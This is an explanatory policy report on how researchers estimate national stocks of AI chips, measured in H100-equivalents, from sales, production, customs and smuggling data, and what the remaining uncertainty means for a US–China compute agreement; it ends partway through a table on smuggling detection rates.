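# Estimating national stocks of AI chips: how the uncertainty narrows and what the remaining error means for an international deal

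## What is being counted, and why a deal needs the count

A national stock of AI chips is the quantity of specialised AI processors that a country holds at a given date. Outside researchers estimate these stocks because computing power ("compute") limits what a country can do with AI, and few governments or companies publish what they hold. The estimates would matter most if two rival states, such as the United States and China, considered limits on AI, because each would want to know how many chips the other has, which neither knows at present.

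The count would enter such a deal twice. Negotiators need it to set a limit, since a cap well above the rival's existing stock has no effect. Later they need it to judge the rival's declaration, meaning the state's own statement of its chips and sites. Current public knowledge leaves a lot of room here. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis that the China-focused newsletter published in spring 2026, arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A Chinese declaration of 2 million and one of 4.5 million would both fit. The gap between them is larger than all the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at about 1.7 million. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, and most public figures on chip stocks go back to its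 databases.)

### Why chips lend themselves to counting

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train AI models and to run them once trained (inference). Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei's Ascend 910 series is the leading Chinese design. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium, and AMD sells a line called Instinct.

Progress in AI also depends on algorithms, but nobody can take an inventory of those, because a program can be copied across a border in seconds. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so buyers and sellers keep accounts of them. Supply is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the five designers just named supply the large majority of the world's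 AI compute, and 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (the assembly of processor and memory into a finished part). The totals below come from company accounts and customs records at these points in the supply chain.

### Stock and flow

A country's compute stock is all the working AI chips attributed to it on a given date. Its flow is the chips it adds in a year or a quarter. People often quote one as if it were the other, which is a large mistake when growth is this fast.

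Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. That would mean two thirds of the computing power in place at the end of 2025 had been installed in the previous year, and about nine tenths in the previous two. Annual installations grew roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

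So an estimate can be rough about chips from 2021, whose share of the total shrinks every quarter, but every figure needs a date. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at just over 15 million. By that spring, researchers using Epoch AI's data were working with 20 million for the end of 2025. At the growth rates above, one quarter's deliveries would account for most of the difference.

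Published stock figures also depart from the definition in two small ways. Epoch AI counts chips once a designer has delivered them, though some wait months for installation, and it does not subtract retired chips. It considers the effect of retirements small because most of the stock is new. A treaty would have to be stricter, because sales records don't show whether a chip has been scrapped or hidden.

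### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a database of more than 180 models of AI accelerator, and they differ so much in speed that a bare count of chips says little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the major AI laboratories now use that format widely for both training and inference.

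Nvidia's H20 is a useful example. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and its peak speed is about 15% (0.1496) of an H100's. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts Chinese purchases up to April 2025 at 1,495,352 chips, but this figure comes from a model and is only as reliable as "about 1.5 million". Multiplying it by 0.1496 gives about 224,000 H100e.

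The factors for other common chips follow from conversions published by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, and from those in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the manual for Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 | 400,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | about 2.3 | 435,000 |
| H100, H800 | Nvidia | 1 | 1 million |
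| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.77 | 1.3 million |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about 0.66 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.34 | 3 million |
| A100 | Nvidia | about 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| H20 | Nvidia | about 0.15 | 6.7 million |

Some of these factors are themselves uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for variants of the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, according to You et al. Someone who knew the exact number of 910Bs in China, but not the mix of variants, could still be off by about 18% either way when converting that number to H100e.

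The US government has used a unit called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes an export rule, since rescinded, that capped many countries' imports at 790 million of these units, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Counts in H100s and in total processing performance mostly agree, because a chip's speed usually halves when the bit length doubles, and negotiators could convert between them.

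### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic performance and leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. That omission matters a lot for two of the chips China bought in large numbers.

Nvidia made the H800 in response to the first US controls, of October 2022. It has roughly the H100's arithmetic speed, so it counts as one full H100e. That overstates its value for large training runs, which spread a single job over thousands of chips, because its connections to other chips are slower. The same measure understates the H20's value for inference, which is often limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. An analyst who on that basis counted each H20 as one H100 for inference would add almost 1.3 million H100e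 to China's total, with no change in the number of chips.

The same gap now appears at world scale. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in 8-bit compute with growth on Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models carry out long, multi-step tasks. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold and inference capacity 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the index assumes each request carries 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text, which makes memory decisive. On that assumption, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight H200s, a much larger ratio than their arithmetic speeds suggest. But in a check with an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half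 the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated.

For now, H100e is still the common unit, and it works reasonably well when the concern is large training runs. A deal concerned with how many AI agents a country could run at once would need another measure as well. In either case, it seems wise to record physical chips by model and convert the counts afterwards, because revising a conversion factor is much quicker than repeating an inspection.

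### Three meanings of "a country's compute"

A chip that an American cloud company owns, keeps in a Malaysian data centre and rents to a Chinese firm is American if chips are counted by owner, Malaysian if by location and Chinese if by user. There are many such chips. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute abroad is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

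Across the AI industry, the country where an activity takes place often differs from the country where the company behind it is based. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find that companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection alone establishes government control. A national total is therefore not necessarily a stockpile the state can use.

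Counting chips by owner probably gives the United States a higher figure than counting them by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI finds about the same share on US soil when it includes all owners, and the 71% leaves out every other American owner. The comparison is loose because the dates and methods differ. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. All five companies except Meta are major cloud providers that rent out part of what they own, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

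China's total depends heavily on whether rented compute is counted. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production add up to about 1.8 million H100e in China. Compute that Chinese firms access remotely adds about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and is the largest single item in the total. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the practice in May 2026, when it was done openly and was legal under US law. In one deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

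King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to put bounds on the total amount rented. She began with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip designers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that run no cloud business, which left 16 million, and then the capacity that American AI laboratories occupy, which left 11 million. Further deductions gave her upper bound of about 9 million H100e open to commercial renters. Her lower bound, about 670,000, is the sum of the rentals by Chinese firms that journalists and company documents have revealed.

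The bounds differ by a factor of 13. Adding them to the 1.8 million in China gives a national total of 2.5 million or nearly 11 million. The upper figure is implausible as an estimate of actual use because Chinese firms would have to have rented everything on the market. King thinks the actual figure is near the lower one if the press reports are accurate. Even the lower bound would raise China's compute by more than 60%, by her estimate.

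Uncertainty about how much cloud compute Chinese firms use differs from the other uncertainties in this subject because nobody has hidden the chips and cloud companies have the records. Many of those companies are American, and as far as King knows, they do not share the figures with the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would settle much of the question without Chinese cooperation.

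Location looks like the best basis for a deal's main count, because inspectors can visit a building, and a state that leaves the agreement keeps the chips on its territory but may lose access to those it rents abroad. Rented compute still adds to a country's capabilities while the contracts last, so it should be listed separately.

### The world total and national shares

The latest world total that several researchers use is 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock has certainly grown since. If two thirds of that total arrived during 2025, and the flow has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock was a little over 30 million at the end of June 2026. A trade-press article, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), cites an Epoch AI finding that more than 60 large sites represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of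 44 million. But some of those sites are still under construction. If the 12 million includes their planned capacity and the 27% does not, dividing one by the other overstates the total, and the lower estimate of about 30 million seems safer.

Epoch AI released the newest estimates of national shares, based on customs records, on 27 October 2026. According to these estimates, 72% of all AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. With a total stock of just over 30 million H100e, these shares amount to more than 20 million H100e in the United States and about 3 million in China.

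The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's reading of the same release, puts it at 60–63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number but about 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty cap on the number of chips would therefore treat the two countries very differently from a cap on H100e.

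These shares fit the other public estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.8 million are physically in China, which is 9% of 20 million. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI, and an error in the shared data would affect both estimates.

### Reading a 90% range

Most of these figures come with a 90% range, which the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number. If an estimator judges well and gives many such ranges, about nine in ten will contain the true number. By convention, the remaining 10% is split equally, so there is a 5% chance that the true number is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

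Epoch AI says most of its ranges for chip sales run from about two thirds of the middle estimate to one and a half times it. The ranges are narrower for companies that disclose more. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI used an estimated 615,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind used an estimated 1.58 million, but the range is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of its business. OpenAI's middle estimate is higher than DeepMind's, but their ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may well have had more.

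Ranges for hidden quantities are usually lopsided. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100e for chips smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of the range is 940,000 above the middle estimate, while the bottom is only 370,000 below it. Documented cases provide a rough lower limit, but there is no comparable evidence for an upper limit.

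King's lower bound of 670,000 is a sum of known cases and the upper bound of 9 million is a physical ceiling, and neither has a stated probability. A 90% range covers only the sources of error that its maker thought to include, which leaves out bookkeeping mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that one such mistake, over Oracle's chips, inflated the estimated world total in its ownership data by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until April 2026. The ends of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, match the sums of the low ends and of the high ends of its four component ranges. A range built this way assumes that all four components are low, or high, at the same time. If their errors are even partly independent, the true 90% range is narrower.

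### What governments have published

Intelligence agencies presumably keep estimates of rival stocks, possibly using satellite images and intercepted messages. Very little of this is public. A ChinaTalk writer could only hope that the US government "secretly maintains a credible estimate".

The clearest official American figure is for annual production, not the total stock of chips. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while You et al., drawing on several industry analysts, estimated about 800,000. They suggest that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, excluding those that used processor parts and memory Huawei had obtained from abroad. If so, a negotiator who took the lower figure for Huawei's total output would underestimate it by a factor of four. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to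 compare national computing capacity and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

China also publishes totals, measured in exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision by June 2025, which converts to about 800,000 H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points to a Chinese government speech that gave the equivalent of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it converts to about 1.6 million H100e, not far below outside estimates of the stock physically in China. Neither total is broken down by chip model or site, and it is unclear whether they include smuggled chips.

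## Counting chips from production, sales and customs records

Official totals are too vague to check, so researchers make their own estimates from supply-chain data. They estimate how many chips each designer sold, compare the result with what the factories could have made, and work out where the chips went. Much of this work uses three public Epoch AI datasets on chip sales, owners and imports. Governments can demand records that these researchers never see, but outsiders can only infer how governments use those records.

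### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. You and colleagues first split the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls. They then divide:

chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price per chip

In spring 2025, Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s. You et al. assume a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, which gives 350,000 to 460,000 chips. For most models, it is also uncertain how much revenue came from each, and prices can be less certain. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some quotes may include part of the server's price.

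Nvidia has provided one direct check. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. In January 2026 You and colleagues corrected a coding error that had made prices too high, found that the corrected model's Hopper estimate exceeded Nvidia's figure, and raised their price assumptions to compensate. That was sensible, but it means the Hopper figure no longer tests the method independently.

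Google's TPUs need a longer chain of estimates, because Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom and neither publishes the number. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% came from custom processors, and Google accounted for roughly 90% of that, or $12 billion. You and colleagues estimate the price from what a TPU costs to make:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin)

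At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The same calculation gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7, while other analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of models can affect estimates of computing power more than the number of chips does. When You and colleagues revised their TPU model in January 2026, mainly by assuming that Google moved to new generations faster, the estimated number of chips rose by 5% and the estimated computing power by 36%. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power shipped doubled to some 2 million H100e.

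Amazon's Trainium chips are the weakest part of the sales data. Amazon builds them for its own data centres, so You and colleagues start from two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judge this to be about half of all Trainium2s and so estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. AMD sells its AI chips to others but combines their sales with those of ordinary server processors in its reports. Its firmest figure is more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024.

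The US government could skip most of these steps by using its legal authority to request Nvidia's invoices, which presumably show the model, quantity and immediate buyer of each shipment. The Chinese government has no such authority over Nvidia, though it can ask the Chinese companies that bought the chips.

### China's legal purchases

ChinaTalk used these sales data to count what Chinese customers bought legally from Nvidia and AMD.

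| Chip | Main period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 to 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
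| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The 90% range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. ChinaTalk attributes most of that uncertainty to the A100. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so an estimate of their sales is also an estimate of Chinese purchases. But it sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess what fraction went to China.

Uncertainty about A100 purchases cannot explain the whole range, however. If Chinese customers had bought no A100s, the total would be about 400,000 H100e. Raising the total to 570,000 by changing only the A100 count would require about 540,000 A100s, nearly three times the central estimate. Errors in the H20 figure probably contribute a good deal, since the assumed range of H20 prices could move the total by about 40,000 H100e in either direction. The count may also omit some early purchases, because Nvidia began shipping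 the A100 in June 2020 and Epoch AI's Nvidia sales series begins in 2022.

The H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, could cause a larger change. The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales to China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nvidia then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, but Huang said later that month that production would restart. Those 250,000 chips would raise China's legal purchases by more than half. ChinaTalk left them out because nobody had confirmed the orders, and a stock estimate should include them only once Nvidia delivers them.

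This is probably the most reliable part of the Chinese total, because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. American officials should be able to narrow the estimate further, because Nvidia and AMD know which customers received their China-specific chips, and they could look up how many A100s they shipped to Chinese addresses.

### Factory output and packaging

Supply-chain data provide a check on sales estimates, since a designer cannot ship more chips than its suppliers can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset on three scarce inputs: advanced silicon wafers, packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the check is to calculate how much of each input the estimated chip sales would have required,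 then compare that with analysts' estimates of supply.

The accuracy of such a ceiling depends on correctly forecasting who gets the capacity. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had allocated to Amazon to predict 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now think Amazon received about 2 million. TSMC knows how many packages it completed for each customer, and Taiwan's government could presumably obtain the number. Outside analysts have to estimate it from TSMC's revenue and reports about its allocations.

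### How memory limits Huawei's output

Factory data matter most for Huawei, which publishes few sales figures. An Ascend chip needs processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and stacks of HBM, and Huawei can finish only as many chips as the scarcer of the two allows:

finished chips = the smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates both quantities. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. A 910C contains two dies, so these alone could have supplied about 1.4 million 910Cs, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making more dies. China had also acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month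 between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At about eight stacks per chip, that is enough memory for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascend chips that year, because they expected Huawei to run short of memory. An estimate based only on SMIC's die production would have been more than 80% higher than their forecast.

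The memory count has its own errors. Some HBM reached China inside non-functional chips, a route that Patel and colleagues exposed, and other routes may still be open. South Korean customs data could give officials a good figure for Samsung's direct shipments but would probably miss memory that traders built into another product.

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ widely. You et al. compared figures from the investment firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department with those from SemiAnalysis. The figures in the last column below are converted using factors of about 0.34 for the 910B and about 0.77 for the 910C, except for the figure from You et al., which is their own.

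| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | about 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |

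Bernstein's chip count is 13% below that of Patel et al., but its total in H100e is about 30% lower because it assumes fewer of the faster 910Cs. You et al. took their 910C estimate largely from SemiAnalysis, which they found more detailed than the others, so the agreement between the top two rows is not independent confirmation.

Revenue provides a more independent test. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That works out to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, or $37,500 for 200,000. The higher price is about what Nvidia charged for a Blackwell chip, which is more than three times as fast as a 910C. Some of the revenue may have come from complete servers, but the higher chip counts still fit the revenue much better than the Commerce Department's figure does, if that figure is read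 as total output.

Forecasts for 2026 differ even more, and the reason matters to anyone planning to use memory as a limit. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's foreign memory would run out. They expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so Huawei's output would fall sharply unless it obtained smuggled memory. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei instead estimates 1.5 million chips, which matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

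The two forecasts almost agree about Chinese-made HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will support about 240,000 chips. Most of the other 1.26 million use memory that Patel and colleagues had left out or expected to be gone:

- 750,000 are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities.
- 430,000 are 910Cs that use the remaining foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025.
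- 80,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses other smuggled HBM.

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for the leading language models and for large-scale inference. Huawei partly avoided this problem by designing the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. A shortage of HBM therefore limits only some of Huawei's chip production, and an analyst who applies the limit to all of it will set the upper bound too low.

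Computing power grows less than the number of chips, which nearly doubles. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, about two thirds more than You and colleagues estimate for 2025. The Ascend 950 has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which makes it slower than the 910C it follows.

ChinaTalk lists nine Chinese chip designers besides Huawei, led by Alibaba's T-Head with an estimated 470,000 chips. Together the nine have sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but their chips are slow and add up to only about 200,000 H100e, compared with Huawei's 700,000. The total for domestic production is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of this uncertainty comes from converting the chips to H100e. Several of these companies plan to go public, and their required filings should make the unit counts more accurate.

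### What customs records add

Sales records show what a company sold, but the buyer may put the chips in another country. Customs records track the goods across borders, and both the exporting and the importing country usually publish totals by product and trading partner. To estimate a stock from these totals, an analyst selects the categories that contain AI servers, estimates how much of their value is AI hardware, divides by a unit price, and subtracts what the country re-exports. Customs records miss chips made and used in the same country, so analysts have to estimate their number from production.

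The main difficulty is that the standard product codes cover all processors and computers, without separating AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, a website's analysis of trade statistics. A rise in import value may also reflect higher prices rather than more chips. Customs services hold much better data than they publish, since individual declarations normally name the sender, the recipient and the goods. Chinese officials could use these declarations to list the companies that import AI servers. American officials could do the same for US exports, but they would need help from other governments because most advanced chips pass through Taiwan.

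Epoch AI's imports dataset, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10%. That is nearly double the figure in Epoch AI's owners dataset, which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Much of the difference may come from coverage, because the 5% leaves out smuggled chips and those from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute (about 3% of the world total) and the smaller designers' 1% brings the share to 9 or 10%. The dates differ, and the match could be partly luck, but Chinese customs may well record some smuggled servers when they arrive. Epoch AI's finding that China reports importing far more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia reports exporting to China also suggests this.

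### China's official capacity figures

A supply-side count also helps in judging a government's own figures for its computing capacity. At 16-bit precision, China's official 788 exaflops for June 2025 come to about 800,000 H100e. The 1,590 exaflops that a ChinaTalk reader quoted for the end of 2025 come to 1.6 million H100e on the same basis, but 800,000 if the figure counts 8-bit operations.

Neither reading fits well with the supply estimates. On the 16-bit reading, China would have added 800,000 H100e in six months. Huawei's entire output for 2025 was about 530,000, and ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in another 312,000 that year. Nearly all of those chips would have had to enter service in the second half of the year, unless data centres were also working through a backlog of H20s. On the 8-bit reading, China's capacity would not have grown in those six months, which is hard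 to believe when Huawei was producing chips at its fastest rate so far.

The most likely explanation is that the two totals cover different things. Computing centres may report capacity when it is planned, built or switched on. The totals may or may not include the private clusters of companies such as ByteDance, and officials may have counted older graphics chips that Epoch AI would leave out. These differences could easily be larger than the uncertainty in Huawei's production. A negotiator who received such a figure in a declaration would need the number format used to measure capacity, the list of sites and the chips at each site before comparing it with other estimates.

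### The American count as Beijing could make it

A Chinese analyst has much better public material. Huang's statement alone covers most of the count. It gives 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells sold outside China by October 2025, which come to 11.5 million H100e if each Blackwell is worth about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and 2.5 million Trainium2s are worth about 1.6 million more, bringing the total to about 17 million. Epoch AI's own total for the end of 2025, without China's share, is about 19 million. The last two months of Nvidia's sales, older A100s and AMD's chips would account for at least part of the difference.

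The same statement shows how easily published numbers can be misread. Huang's slide said 6 million Blackwell GPUs because Nvidia had begun to count the two dies in each Blackwell package separately. An analyst who missed the small print would overcount by 7.5 million H100e, more than a third of the world's stock at the time.

Working out which of these chips are American is harder. Nvidia's filings can also mislead here. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* points out that the widely repeated figure of 46% of Nvidia's revenue coming from four customers refers to direct customers. Epoch AI notes that, in chip sales generally, direct customers can be companies that assemble servers and pass them on. For its dataset of chip owners, Epoch AI therefore combines company disclosures with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases, and puts whatever it cannot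 assign into a category called "Other".

At the end of 2025, the five large American cloud and internet companies held about 14.2 million of 20 million H100e, or 71%. Chinese companies held just over 1 million through official channels, and SpaceXAI about 600,000. That leaves a little over 4 million in "Other". The sales total already includes these chips, and only their owners are uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the most important group in this category is neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest of them, the American company CoreWeave, probably owned more than SpaceXAI did. The rest belong to scientific laboratories, businesses that buy their own hardware, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. These government-supported projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and overlap with the neoclouds.

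On these central estimates, American companies therefore owned between 15 million H100e and, if every chip in "Other" was theirs, 19 million. Errors in the underlying sales figures would widen this range somewhat. It would still be proportionally much narrower than the range for China, mainly because the large American buyers and sellers are public companies that have to report to investors.

Location is harder to establish from these records, because American cloud companies also build abroad and the owners dataset does not record where the chips are. If the customs-based share of 72% is right, about 14.4 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025. Building and power permits could help a Chinese analyst find individual sites and estimate their size, but they do not show which chips are inside. Purchase announcements are weaker evidence. The Institute for Progress reports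 that in March 2026 Huang predicted at least $1 trillion in sales of Nvidia's two newest chip generations through 2027, but that figure covers buyers worldwide and includes chips not yet made.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is more than the world's stock at the end of 2025, so these totals need frequent updating. The methods also need updating. Until 2025, Google bought nearly all the TPUs Broadcom made, so an analyst could treat Broadcom's TPU revenue as a record of Google's purchases. You et al. expect TPU deliveries to Anthropic and other cloud companies to begin in 2026, after which that revenue will cover chips with several different owners.

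## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the part of China's stock that outsiders know least about. Most of them are already in the world total, because Nvidia or a server maker sold them legally to someone in another country, but no public record shows how many then went on to China. Legal purchases and domestic production appear in company accounts, while smuggling becomes public only when a prosecutor, customs officer or journalist uncovers a case. Nobody knows what share of the trade they uncover. The true amount is four times the known amount if that share is a quarter, and ten times if it is a tenth.

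Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so Beijing could probably learn how many have been smuggled in by asking the buyers. Washington would probably find this harder. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that the US agency that enforces the controls had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit what those officers can investigate inside China.

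The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which covers chips that smugglers physically moved into China through the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips that buyers in China obtained, and then combined the results.

### Chips missing from the supply chain

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, and left out attempts that it knew had failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power:

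- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors allege that people connected to this American server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts that to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100e.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, mostly from the Blackwell generation, come to 111,000 H100e.

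The other ten cases total about 28,000 H100e and range from a student with six chips to a company accused of diverting 10,000.

These are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a middle value of 80%. The last step corrects for cases that nobody has caught:

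smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

Using the midpoint for both large cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e, and counting 80% of that leaves about 150,000. The total then depends on the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

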